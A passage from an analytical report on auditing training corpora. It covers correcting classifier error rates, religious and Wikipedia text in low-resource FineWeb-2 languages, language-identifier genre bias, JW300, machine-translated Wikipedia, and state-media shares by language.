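If the auditor only needs the total for each category, a hand-labelled sample is enough. A classifier is useful when the auditor needs a label for every publisher, for example to compare many years or to extract all the religious text. The auditor can then use the hand-labelled sample to measure the classifier's errors.

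Two numbers describe these errors for a given category. Sensitivity is the share of religious publishers, for example, that the classifier labels as religious. Specificity is the share of all other publishers that it correctly labels as something else. The share that it reports is the sum of its correct and false labels:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

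Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, an observed 9% becomes 0.06 / 0.77, or 7.8%, and an observed 4% becomes 0.01 / 0.77, or 1.3%.

| Observed | Corrected | Correctly labelled | Wrongly labelled | Labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 7.8% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 31% |
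| 4% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 74% |

False positives dominate in rare categories for the same reason that text labelled as a small language is often mislabelled text from a large one. When almost all publishers are non-religious and 3% of those are mislabelled as religious, the false positives make up about 3% of the whole table, however few religious publishers there are.

High accuracy in a balanced test can hide this problem. Half of the sites in the government test by Bozzolan and colleagues were governmental, compared with only 1.1% in the random sample by Longpre and colleagues. If a classifier correctly labels 96% of governmental sites and 96% of other sites, and 1.1% of all sites are governmental, it will label 5% of sites as governmental, and about four fifths of those labels will be wrong.

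The correction is sensitive to small errors in specificity. Suppose the auditor estimates specificity from 300 non-religious publishers, of which the classifier labels nine as religious. The estimate is 0.97, but the Wilson interval runs from 0.944 to 0.984. An observed religious share of 4% could then correspond to a true share from 0% to 3.1%. If the formula gives a negative result, either the specificity is higher than estimated or the low observed share is due to chance.

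An auditor also has to measure sensitivity and specificity on publishers like the ones under study. In Sachs's balanced test, the specificity for Catholic text was 94.1%. Suppose that a collection of Indonesian religious text is 90% Muslim, 7% Protestant and 3% Catholic. His classifier would label 6.5% of it as Catholic. Correcting with the specificity from the balanced test gives 0.7%, far below the true 3%. The corrected figure is too low because the classifier mislabels Protestant text as Catholic more often than it does Muslim text, and the balanced test has a far larger share of Protestant text than the collection. An auditor with several categories should therefore use the whole table of errors and solve for all the shares at once.

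An audit that counts words should also measure its classification error in words. A classifier that fails mostly on tiny sites has little effect on a word count, but one mistake about a large publisher could ruin it. Labelling the largest publishers by hand removes that risk and leaves only the errors on smaller publishers to correct.

Bozzolan and colleagues give a useful example of measuring errors in a rare category. They had two models look for adult sites among the 10,000 highest-ranked websites on a popularity list. One was the fast gpt-oss and the other the slower but more accurate Muse Glimmer. They then checked a sample from each combination of answers:

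| Models that labelled the site as adult | Sites | Checked | Adult | Estimated adult sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 482 | 50 | 49 | 472 |
| Only gpt-oss | 101 | 73 | 10 | 14 |
| Only Muse Glimmer | 50 | 44 | 31 | 35 |
| Neither | 9,367 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 521 sites, or 5.2%. The fast model had labelled 583 sites as adult, or 5.8%, and about one in six of those labels was wrong. These figures give it a sensitivity of about 0.93 and a specificity of about 0.99.

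The sensitivity is less certain than it looks because it depends on how many adult sites are among the 9,367 that neither model flagged. A check of 150 of these found none, but the rate could still be as high as 2.5%, or 234 missed sites, which would lower the fast model's sensitivity to about 0.64. An auditor should therefore check many of the sites that the classifier rejected, especially if a single missed publisher could be large.

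The most practical remedy for false positives is to check every publisher that the classifier puts in a rare category. With the error rates from the earlier example, if the classifier labels 400 of 10,000 publishers as religious, a coder who reads all 400 will find about 104 that are. The estimate then no longer depends on specificity, so dividing 104 by the sensitivity of 0.80 gives 130 religious publishers, or 1.3%. The auditor also has a list of 104 confirmed names.

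## Religious and encyclopaedic text in the smallest corpora

In many of the smallest corpora, most of the text comes from religious bodies and encyclopaedias. Penedo and colleagues inspected the FineWeb-2 data for more than 500 languages and found that many corpora came almost entirely from Bible sites, Wikipedia or both. Of the 1,868 language-script pairs, 1,320 (about 70%) drew more than half of their documents from Bible- or Wikipedia-related websites. Bible sites account for most of these cases, since Wikipedia supplies only a small part of the text in most languages.

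### How the FineWeb-2 team counted

The team calculated what share of the documents in each low-resource language came from each domain. They averaged each domain's share across the languages, then looked through the domains with the highest averages and labelled the Bible and Wikipedia sites by hand. This produced a list of 39 Bible-related domains, such as ebible.org and biblegateway.com, and four domains of Wikipedia and its sister projects. They then added up the shares of the listed domains in each corpus.

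Averaging favours sites that publish in many languages. Suppose one site supplies 10% of the documents in each of 1,000 corpora, and a diocese supplies every document in a single corpus. Averaged across 1,868 corpora, the first site's share is 5.4% and the diocese's is 0.05%. The diocese would probably not make the list, even though its corpus is entirely religious. The list also has no Quran sites, and it would omit a site that copies Wikipedia articles under its own name. The count is therefore probably too low as a measure of all religious and encyclopaedic text.

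A fixed list of sites can also include the wrong text. Every page on jw.org, the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, counts as Bible-related, although the site also carries magazines. To find out how much scripture a corpus contains, an auditor would have to read a sample from each listed site.

Most of the affected corpora are tiny. Only 474 of the 1,868 pairs have more than 1,000 documents, so all 1,320 could be among the remaining 1,394. Together, those remaining pairs have at most 1.4 million documents, less than 0.03% of FineWeb-2. Swahili alone has 1.2 million. The 70% is a share of language labels, so it can't be applied to the text as a whole or to mid-resource languages. The pattern does extend beyond corpora with a handful of pages. Only 642 pairs have 100 documents or fewer, so at least 678 of the 1,320 have more than 100.

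### Language identifiers that learn from Bible text

Penedo and colleagues give two reasons for the pattern: many languages have little text online, and language identification software has often been trained on the Bible. If an identifier recognises Bible text more reliably than other text, a corpus built with it will contain a larger share of religious text than the web does.

GlotLID, the language identifier behind FineWeb-2, was trained on sources such as Wikipedia, news sites and three religious collections, one of them from the Jehovah's Witnesses. In *GlotLID*, Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023) explain that they generally avoided text from web crawls because its language labels are unreliable. For many languages, this left only the Bible. In *ConLID*, Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues (2025) sorted GlotLID's training data by genre. The data had 1,938 language labels, not counting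 161 for undetermined text. Of these 1,938, 1,254 (65%) had only Bible text, and another 512 had Bible text alongside other genres.

Foroutan and colleagues tested how much this matters by training an identifier on the Bible portion alone and running it on other kinds of text. The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Test text | Languages with at least 10,000 training sentences | Languages with fewer |
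|---|---|---|
| Bible | 0.996 | 0.988 |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights | 0.885 | 0.796 |
| Stories and books | 0.852 | 0.764 |
| News and Wikipedia | 0.800 | 0.751 |
| Chat logs, web text and translation data | 0.593 | 0.643 |

The identifier was almost perfect on Bible text and much worse on text resembling ordinary web pages. Some of the drop may be due to harder languages or unreliable labels, because each row covers a different set of languages, from 1,768 in the first row to 306 in the last.

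GlotLID shows a similar gap. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked more than 80 volunteers to mark which parts of real web pages were in their language. GlotLID's F1 score (out of 100) was 68.6 on this text and 93.0 on Bible text. This comparison has the same weakness, because one test covered 96 languages and the other 927. The Bible score is also probably inflated, because the test text likely overlaps with GlotLID's training data.

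Foroutan and colleagues found that language identifiers scored fairly well on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for many languages they had learned only from the Bible. The average score across 95 such languages was 0.78 with standard training and 0.80 with a new method designed to make identifiers less dependent on genre. However, the declaration is a formal, edited translation, so it is probably easier to recognise than a forum post.

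An auditor can calculate how unequal recognition would change the provenance mix. If x is the true religious share of a language's pages, and the identifier finds a fraction r₁ of the religious pages and r₂ of the others, then

religious share in the corpus = x·r₁ / (x·r₁ + (1 − x)·r₂).

If 40% of the pages are religious, and the identifier finds 95% of these but only 40% of the rest, 61% of the pages in the corpus will be religious.

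Later filtering steps could widen the gap between religious and secular text. FineWeb-2 sets each language's confidence cut-off based on the scores of the documents labelled as that language. If most of these documents are Bible pages with high scores, secular pages may fall below the cut-off. For languages without a Wikipedia, FineWeb-2 also used GlotLID's training text to set the thresholds of some quality filters. A page in such a language may have to resemble Bible text in surface features, such as how its lines end, to stay in the corpus.

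An identifier's bias towards certain genres carries over into new training or test data when researchers build that data from its output. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing identifiers, including GlotLID, to choose pages for their volunteers to label, because random web pages would almost never have been in a small language. They acknowledge that this favours the genres those identifiers already recognise. Some volunteers had few pages to label because the identifiers had found little in their language.

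How much the loop adds to the religious share is unknown. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite the FineWeb-2 paper as showing that GlotLID leans towards religious text. But a corpus could be 90% Bible pages either because GlotLID missed the secular ones or because there were hardly any, and the count in that paper can't separate these causes. One way to find out would be to check how many pages GlotLID recognises from secular sites that speakers have submitted to Common Crawl's Web Languages Project.

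### The organisations behind the Bible sites

Some of the 39 domains belong to Bible societies, which translate and distribute scripture, such as the American Bible Society (americanbible.org). Others belong to missions such as Global Recordings Network (globalrecordings.net), which, according to *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024), distributes Bible stories and evangelistic messages as audio. Two denominations, the Jehovah's Witnesses and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (churchofjesuschrist.org), publish on their own sites.

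The site that hosts a translation may not have produced it. SIL International, a US-based Bible translation organisation, is a major producer, but its name doesn't appear among the 39 domains. SIL also supplies text directly to researchers. *The eBible Corpus* (Åkerman, Baines and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of Bible translations for work on low-resource languages, and four of the ten people who wrote it were at SIL.

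Text from these publishers also appears in MADLAD-400. Hutchinson reports that its builders audited a preliminary version with 498 languages and found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of them. They also found significant amounts of Jehovah's Witnesses text in 37 and Latter-day Saints text in two, and reported no significant amounts of Quran text. The 141 languages are 28% of the total, but this isn't comparable with FineWeb-2's 70% because the two teams used different thresholds and FineWeb-2 has far more very small languages.

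### JW300 and the question of permission

Before corpora like FineWeb-2 existed, many researchers relied on JW300, a 2019 collection of text from jw.org. In *JW300*, Agić and Vulić report 1.33 million articles and 109 million sentences in more than 300 languages, mainly from the magazines *Watchtower* and *Awake!*. The articles were translations of one another, so researchers could use them to train translation programs for languages with little other data. Masakhane, a grassroots project for African language technology, used the collection.

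In 2023, CIPIT, a centre for intellectual property law at Strathmore University in Nairobi, found that jw.org's copyright notice prohibited text and data mining. The Masakhane project asked for permission, but the Jehovah's Witnesses refused, according to the case study *Masakhane*. The project then stopped using the collection of jw.org text and turned to text from its own community, according to CIPIT's *"AI for Good" Case 1*.

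Accounts of JW300's withdrawal differ. Van Gassen (2026) writes in *Open but Incompatible* that OPUS, a public library of translated text, removed it after a legal audit. But Palen-Michel, Kim and Lignos (2022) had already written in *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* that it was unavailable because it had been distributed without permission. If van Gassen means CIPIT's audit, the withdrawal came before the audit.

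CIPIT also describes JW300 as consisting mainly of Bible translations, but its creators say it came mainly from the two magazines. This is an easy mistake when sorting text by publisher. The *Watchtower* has a religious publisher, but its articles are modern prose, so a model could learn quite different vocabulary from them than from scripture.

Although JW300 was withdrawn, training data still includes text from its publisher, the Jehovah's Witnesses. Pages from jw.org reach FineWeb-2 through Common Crawl, and GlotLID was trained on the publisher's text for some of its languages.

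### Copied, automated and translated articles on Wikipedia

Some Wikipedia editions contain few articles that people wrote in the language, although Wikipedia seems a more neutral source. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) ran every non-English edition through cleaning steps usually applied to web crawls. They removed text in the wrong script, then exact duplicates, then articles that were more than 85% similar to another. These steps removed 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters, because most of the deleted articles were short.

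Near-duplicates made up most of the deletions. They were especially common in editions where bots, programs that edit automatically, had created articles from templates. A bot can fill in the name, population and area of thousands of towns and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Four large editions lost many articles in this step:

| Edition | Articles | Removed as near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
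| Cebuano (Philippines) | 6.1 million | 80% |
| Vietnamese | 1.3 million | 58% |
| Swedish | 2.6 million | 47% |
| Dutch | 2.1 million | 35% |

Removing exact duplicates cut the Yoruba edition's 33,819 articles by almost 60%. Many of the duplicates contained only the word "Ìtọ́kasí" (reference). In the Dagbani edition, 48 pages about places in Ghana had identical text. The script filter caught articles that editors had left partly in English. The Assamese article on Alexander Fleming, for example, was mostly a copy of the English one.

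A small edition can still be good. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers by how much text survived, and 113 editions in the languages with the fewest resources were in the top tier. They suggest that these editions have dedicated moderators.

Deduplicating a web corpus would remove much of the templated text. With FineWeb-2's settings, two documents with a similarity of 0.85 have about a 99% chance of being flagged as duplicates. CulturaX is more likely to retain templated text, because its builders skipped deduplication in small languages.

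Deduplication doesn't remove translated articles, which can all differ from one another. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked the origins of 889 articles on selected concepts. It flagged an article if someone had created it with Wikipedia's translation tool, if its creator's username ended in "bot", or if accounts with such usernames made up more than half of its recent editors. It flagged 13.3% of the articles overall and 41.5% in Swahili (44 of 106), but at most 7% in most European editions. In Vietnamese it flagged 13%, compared with the 58% that Tatariya and colleagues removed. The two figures are compatible if bots mostly write about minor places and species while people write about well-known concepts.

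The translation tag shows that an article began as a translation, but not whether an editor later corrected it. Volunteers working on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review (2025) that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine's own audit of the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, suggested that more than two thirds of the longer pages had machine-translated passages. These are estimates, and the volunteers' figures may not come from a systematic sample.

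Editors of a larger edition, often the English one, probably wrote the original text of machine-translated articles. Translation errors can also spread to language models and language identifiers, because developers train both on Wikipedia, which is sometimes the largest online source in a small language. Tatariya and colleagues had to filter by script because most identifiers that cover all of Wikipedia's languages had been trained on Wikipedia and couldn't serve as an independent check.

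### Arguments about using religious text

Researchers use the Bible because it exists in more than 2,000 languages, many translations are freely available, and the numbered verses make it easy to match sentences across languages, as *Omnilingual MT* (2026) points out. Bible translators also take great care. According to Jehovah's Witnesses of South Africa's *Historic First* (2025), the group's translators spent over six years on the first complete Bible in Sepulana, a South African language, and aimed for modern, natural wording. Few websites in small languages receive that much attention. Without religious text, researchers may have to leave some languages out.

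However, the text covers few subjects and is often old-fashioned. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026), which itself relies mainly on a Bible translation, calls Bible collections a "resource of last resort". Other edited text sometimes exists. Palen-Michel and colleagues collected 31.6 million characters of Northern Ndebele from Voice of America news sites when Wikipedia had none.

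Hutchinson raises a different objection, that researchers treat sacred texts as mere data. Many translators wanted to win converts, and some worked alongside colonial governments. Yet papers in computational linguistics mostly describe the Bible as large, convenient and multilingual, and seldom mention that it is religious. The communities concerned are often marginalised. Hutchinson examined 88 papers that mention the Bible, and 48% of them dealt with Indigenous languages.

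Whether a use is acceptable depends partly on the ethical theory, so a dataset could be acceptable under one theory and not under another. Someone who judges actions by their consequences would compare the benefits of better language technology with the harms, which might include offensive mistranslations of scripture or payments for translations that help fund missionary work. Someone who judges actions by rules would ask whether the translators received fair pay, whether the people whose voices were recorded agreed, and whether the right members of the community took part.

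Hutchinson also discusses the Kenyan legal scholar Mutua, who argues that the spread of Christianity and Islam among Indigenous peoples amounted to cultural genocide. If so, researchers who use the resulting religious translations might be complicit in it. Hutchinson thinks the term fits some cases but is perhaps too strong for others, because communities have combined Christianity with their own traditions and used Bible translations to keep their languages alive.

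The paper recommends that researchers discuss the ethics openly, consider more than one ethical theory, study how religious text differs from other text, be open about their own religious and cultural positions, and listen to marginalised communities. It doesn't ask them to stop using religious text, and it doesn't try to weigh the benefits against the harms.

This advice is easiest to follow when a researcher deliberately picks a Bible translation. Nobody picked the Bible pages in FineWeb-2 one by one, and consulting speakers of more than a thousand languages would be a huge task. Publishing the religious share of each corpus is much easier and would let speakers see what a model may have learned from.

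### Effects on models

Researchers have done little to measure how religious text changes what language models write. The FineWeb-2 paper states that its tests didn't measure bias. It also reports tests of models in only 14 languages, all with far larger corpora than the Bible-heavy ones. It is therefore not known whether a chatbot gives more religious answers in a language it learned mostly from the Bible.

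This text reaches finished models. The language model Apertus, released in 2025, was trained partly on FineWeb-2. Its developers selected high-quality documents in 20 large languages and sampled documents at random in all the others (*Apertus*, 2025). Random sampling keeps the mix of sources roughly the same, so if 80% of a corpus came from Bible sites, about 80% of the sample would too.

Most experiments with religious text concern translation, and many test models only on more Bible text. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025) reviews several. In one, researchers added dictionary entries to Bible text for Basque and Navajo and saw no improvement, but they tested the models on Bible verses, which may not need the everyday words that a dictionary adds. Another study trained translation models for over 1,000 languages and also tested them on the Bible.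 These results show how well the models translate scripture, but the models could do much worse on a news report or a medical leaflet.

*OpenBibleTTS* (2026) did test computer-generated speech on other material, using systems trained on Bible recordings. Listeners in ten languages rated one of these systems, EveryVoice, highest on Bible text, but its ratings fell on encyclopaedic and conversational sentences. In the low-resource languages, though, it handled the change of subject better than the other systems, including Google's Gemini, which hadn't been trained on these recordings alone. Training on the Bible may therefore be the best option in a language with little other data, even if it may be a handicap in a language with plenty.

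Tatariya and colleagues directly tested the effect of cleaning Wikipedia by training language models on the original editions and on the cleaned ones. The models trained on cleaned text mostly did as well or better, and the gains were largest for the poorest editions. Removing thousands of templated articles therefore seems to do a model little harm, even in a language with few articles.

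## State media in low- and mid-resource languages

In languages with more text than the Bible-dominated ones, state media (news outlets that a government owns, funds or controls) can supply a noticeable share of a corpus. Li and colleagues measured this share with WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million state media pages from 136 countries in 114 languages. The share was highest in Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim people in north-western China, at 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2.

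"State media" here includes editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets such as Russia's RT, so a high share can mean a lot of propaganda, public-service news, or both.

### Building the list of outlets

Li and colleagues took their outlets from State Media Monitor, a project of a media and journalism research centre. The monitor lists each organisation's assets, such as television channels and newspapers, but only occasionally gives their web addresses. The team gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older language model, each organisation's name, country and list of assets, along with four worked examples. They asked it to return an official address for each asset or "No URL found". They then checked the results manually and searched for replacements for wrong or dead addresses. The final list has 1,183 addresses for 1,910 assets in 173 countries.

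Li and colleagues then extracted every page on a matching domain from FineWeb, which has English pages from 2013 to 2025, and from FineWeb-2, which has pages in other languages up to 2024. They kept only countries with more than 10,000 state-media pages and languages with more than 100,000 pages of any kind, so the dataset has no figures for the smallest languages.

A manual check like this catches wrong addresses but not missing ones. If a broadcaster runs a separate site for each language and the list includes only its main site, the audit will miss the others.

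### Seven levels of control, reduced to two

State Media Monitor asks three questions about each outlet. State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix* gives the tests:

- **Funding:** does direct state support make up at least half of the annual budget?
- **Governance:** does the government own most of the outlet, or appoint most of its board on political grounds?
- **Editorial control:** does the state prevent journalists from making their own editorial decisions?

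The answers place an outlet in one of seven categories. The counts below come from State Media Monitor's *The World's State and Public Media Database* (2026), which covers 588 organisations.

| Category | State controls funding | State controls governance | State controls coverage | Organisations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-controlled | yes | yes | yes | 367 |
| Captured public | partly or indirectly | yes | yes | 79 |
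| Captured private | partly or indirectly | no | yes | 47 |
| Independent, state-funded and state-managed | yes | yes | no | 50 |
| Independent, state-funded | yes | no | no | 15 |
| Independent, state-managed | no | yes | no | 12 |
| Independent public | no | no | no | 18 |

For most of their analysis, Li and colleagues merged the top three categories into "controlled" and the other four into "independent". The two-way label therefore depends entirely on whether officials steer an outlet's coverage, which State Media Monitor calls the most difficult question to assess. An auditor can look up a budget or a rule for appointing a board, but has to infer editorial control from the outlet's record. The released dataset keeps all seven categories, so other researchers can group them differently.

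### Shares by language

Some outlets in the list have no grade, so the controlled and independent parts don't always add up to 100%. The last column is the state-media share multiplied by its controlled part.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | From state media | Of these, controlled | Of these, independent | Controlled share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% | 0.0% | 10.4% |
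| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 586,000 | 7.0% | 95.5% | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85.1% | 14.9% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
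| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% | 24.7% | 0.1% |

Russian has about 7 million state-media pages and Uyghur about 30,000, but state media makes up a much smaller share of the Russian text because Russian has so much other text. Hausa, a West African language, and Khmer, the language of Cambodia, have almost equal state-media shares but opposite labels.

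The ungraded pages matter most in Uyghur, Turkmen and Belarusian, where they make up more than a third of the state-media total. The ones in Belarusian can't come from Belarus, because every page from that country's outlets is labelled "controlled". Poland is a likely source, since it funds Belsat, a broadcaster for Belarusian audiences, and about 117,000 non-English pages from Polish outlets have no grade. If so, part of the 7.8% comes from a government that opposes the Belarusian government.

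All these figures are shares of all pages, whatever their genre. State media's share of news pages must be higher, but Li and colleagues didn't calculate it.

The share of state media also depends on the corpus. According to *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, HPLT 2.0 has about 442,000 Uyghur documents, nearly three times as many as FineWeb-2. If it contained only the same 30,000 state-media pages, their share would be 6.7%, though it probably contains more. The 17.8% figure is for FineWeb-2 and can't be generalized to all Uyghur web text.

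### Which countries supply Hausa

Li and colleagues report totals by language and by country but don't break down each language by country. The totals can still rule out some countries as the main source of a language's pages. Most Hausa speakers live in Nigeria, but Nigerian state outlets have only 323 pages in all languages other than English. The Hausa total is about 40,000 pages, so more than 99% of them must come from elsewhere.

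The pages labelled "independent" probably come from European broadcasters. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) lists Hausa news from the BBC, Germany's Deutsche Welle and France's RFI, all of which would have that label. Deutsche Welle appears to be a major supplier. In the three African languages it publishes in, independent outlets supply 6.8% (Hausa), 4.3% (Swahili) and 3.7% (Amharic) of all pages, compared with only 0.7% in Somali, where the BBC publishes but Deutsche Welle doesn't.

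The BBC's contribution looks too small. All British outlets have 81,300 pages in languages other than English. If the BBC supplied the Welsh and Scottish Gaelic pages, those two languages account for more than half of that total, which leaves about 35,000 pages for the BBC's other languages, including ten in Africa. The list of addresses may have missed many of the BBC's foreign-language sections.

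Voice of America and China Radio International also publish in Hausa, and both would count as controlled. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026) gives the size of the text available from each site:

| Hausa site | Words |
|---|---|
| *Leadership* (Nigerian newspaper) | 487,000 |
| Voice of America | 185,000 |
| BBC | 157,000 |
| China Radio International | 104,000 |
| Deutsche Welle | 52,000 |

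WorldStateMedia, however, has only about 1,100 controlled pages in Hausa. One likely reason is that Voice of America's Hausa service is on voahausa.com, but the entry Li and colleagues print for the broadcaster lists only voanews.com. The 7.0% and the controlled part of it are therefore probably both too low. Nigerian newspapers such as *Leadership* are private, so their pages are in the other 93%.

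### Which countries supply Uyghur

About 17,300 of the Uyghur pages come from controlled outlets and 12,300 from ungraded ones. China and the United States are the most likely sources of the controlled pages. Nearly all the ungraded pages must come from other countries, because nearly every Chinese and American page has a grade. Kazakhstan and Turkey are plausible sources because both have Uyghur communities and many ungraded pages (about 172,000 and 222,000, respectively).

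Some of the pages may not be in Uyghur. *MC²* (2023), which presents a corpus of minority languages in China, found that CulturaX often confused Uyghur with Kazakh in Arabic script. FineWeb-2 used a different language identifier, which may make this mistake more or less often. An auditor would need a Uyghur speaker to read a sample, especially of the pages from Kazakhstan.

The split between China and the United States matters because their outlets give very different accounts of events in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. The Uyghur service of Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, published early reports of mass detentions there, as the Columbia Journalism Review recounts. Li and colleagues label Radio Free Asia "controlled", as they do China's state press. The 10.4% of Uyghur pages that come from controlled outlets could therefore include an unknown share that contradicts Beijing's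 line.

It is also unclear whether the dataset includes Radio Free Asia's Uyghur pages. The list's entry for Radio Free Asia is "rfa.org/english". Li and colleagues say they matched domains, which would include the Uyghur section of rfa.org, but a match on the full address would exclude it. Anyone with the released dataset could settle both questions by counting the Uyghur pages by country and address.

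Even a complete list of media outlets would miss some official text. *CMHG* (2025), a collection of articles and headlines in Chinese minority languages, drew only 15% of its Uyghur articles from news media. Its other sources include the Xinjiang government's website, whose text is not counted in the 17.8% because a government portal is not a news outlet.

The balance may change in newer crawls. According to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Uyghur Reader*, China greatly expanded state radio in Uyghur and Tibetan as US-funded outlets went off air. But radio leaves little text on the web, and Radio Free Asia announced in February 2026 that its Uyghur service had resumed.

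### Serbian pages with a Bosnian label

The country totals also show an error in the language labels. FineWeb-2 has about a million state-media pages labelled Bosnian, but outlets in Bosnia have only 92,800 non-English pages, so more than 90% of the "Bosnian" pages must come from other countries. Serbian outlets have 991,000 non-English pages. Only about 250,000 of these can be under the two Serbian labels, so most of the rest are probably labelled Bosnian.

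HPLT 3.0 had a similar problem. Oepen and colleagues explain that their language identifier had no label for Serbian in Latin script, so it classified most of that text as Bosnian and some as Croatian. FineWeb-2 has this label, but apparently applies it to only a small part of the Latin-script Serbian text.

The 7.0% for Latin-script Serbian is therefore based on 586,000 pages that may not be typical. When both Serbian labels are combined with the Bosnian one, state media account for about 4.9% of 26 million pages. This figure is less precise about language but doesn't depend on an unreliable distinction.

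### How new grades change the results

When State Media Monitor regraded the US Agency for Global Media in 2025, 9.2 million English pages, about 12% of all the English pages in WorldStateMedia, moved from "independent" to "controlled". State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025), updated in October 2026, justifies the grade by citing recent reported interference at Voice of America under government-appointed managers. In January 2026 the broadcaster NPR reported that an agency executive had urged the Persian service not to book guests who might criticise President Trump. In March four Voice of America journalists sued, alleging that management had suppressed coverage. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case.

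None of this is evidence about the older Voice of America articles in the dataset, which have the same grade. The updated profile also limits the grade to Voice of America and the Office of Cuba Broadcasting. It treats Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty as separate non-profit organisations that "require individual assessments", but Li and colleagues list these two under the agency and give them its grade.

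The 2026 edition would change the audit again:

- **Indonesia:** The broadcasters TVRI and RRI returned from independent to state-controlled. Under the 2025 grades, all 50,100 of Indonesia's non-English pages count as independent, so most or all of them would probably change sides.
- **Spain:** The national broadcaster RTVE moved in the opposite direction. About three quarters of Spain's 1.2 million non-English pages count as controlled under the 2025 grades, and RTVE's pages would no longer be among them.
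- **Hungary:** Nine organisations left the list after a change of government in April 2026. An auditor who used only the new list could lose many of Hungary's 1.5 million non-English pages, although the text in the corpus had not changed.
- **China:** The news agency Xinhua moved from "state-controlled" to "captured public" because State Media Monitor could not show that the state provides most of its funding. Both categories count as controlled, so the two-way label stays the same.

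Li and colleagues plan to match each page to the grade for the year it was crawled, but the public grades go back only to 2022, while FineWeb includes pages crawled as early as 2013. For the older pages, it may be best to report the results under two or more editions of the grades.

### From 118 million pages to 58 million

Common Crawl often saves the same page in several crawls. FineWeb is deduplicated within each crawl but not across crawls, because models trained on text deduplicated this way performed better than models trained on fully deduplicated text. A single article can therefore appear in the corpus dozens of times.

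To count distinct articles, Li and colleagues kept only the latest copy of each web address:

| | All copies | One copy per address | Average copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79 million | 21 million | 3.8 |
| Other languages | 39 million | 37 million | 1.05 |
| Total | 118 million | 58 million | 2.0 |

Almost all of the reduction is in English. FineWeb-2 was already deduplicated across crawls within each language, so few repeated addresses remained. Li and colleagues also compared 3,000 articles that shared an address with another copy. The text was identical in 59% of cases, and the rest differed slightly in headers, footers or layout.

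The larger figure is the better measure of how much state media text is in a model's training data if its developer trains on every crawl. Li and colleagues recommend the smaller figure for systems that search the articles, and it also better measures state media's output. It still overcounts original stories, because the same text at two addresses counts twice.

Comparing raw page counts between English and other languages can be misleading because the English pages repeat more often. English makes up two thirds of the 118 million pages but only 36% of the 58 million distinct ones. By the raw count, Russian state media look more active in English (8.3 million pages) than in other languages (6.2 million). If their English pages repeat as often as the average English page, only about 2.2 million are distinct, well below the figure for other languages.

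### The English trend and publishers that block crawlers

Among English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues used the 2025 grades for every year, so changes in outlets' grades can't have caused the rise. Under the 2022 grades, which count the US agency as independent, the share still rose from 33% to 82%.

The controlled share rose for two main reasons. In late 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent ones held steady, which raised the controlled share from about 40% to 60%. Later, the number of independent pages fell, and the controlled share rose from 68% in early 2023 to 80% in May 2024 and 93% by June 2025.

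State media became a smaller part of the English corpus over the whole period, from 0.36% of pages to 0.19%. These shares make it possible to estimate the number of pages in a single crawl:

| | First crawl, 2013 | Last crawl, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All English pages | 215 million | 197 million |
| Controlled state media | about 300,000 | about 350,000 |
| Independent state media | about 470,000 | about 21,000 |

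Controlled pages therefore increased by only about a sixth between the two crawls, while independent pages fell by more than 95%. In early 2017 a crawl had about a million controlled pages, so their number was falling even as their share rose. Controlled media's share reached 93% mainly because independent public media had almost disappeared from the corpus, not because controlled pages had multiplied.

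Li and colleagues attribute the recent fall to publishers that block crawlers. A site owner can do this with a robots.txt file, which lists the programs that may not visit the site, and many news publishers have used one to keep their articles out of AI training data. This explanation fits the sudden fall in independent pages and the much smaller change in controlled ones. But Li and colleagues inferred it from the page counts and don't report checking the broadcasters' robots.txt files. A change in which pages Common Crawl collects, or a broadcaster's move to a new domain, could also have contributed. An auditor could test the explanation by comparing archived copies of each site's robots.txt with the dates when its pages disappeared.

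There is less evidence for other languages, because Li and colleagues give figures by crawl only for English and FineWeb-2 ends in April 2024, before the steepest part of the fall. If broadcasters in languages such as Nynorsk and Māori have since blocked crawlers, FineWeb-2's shares for those languages may be too high for newer corpora. The released pages include dates, so a researcher could at least check each language for the start of a decline.

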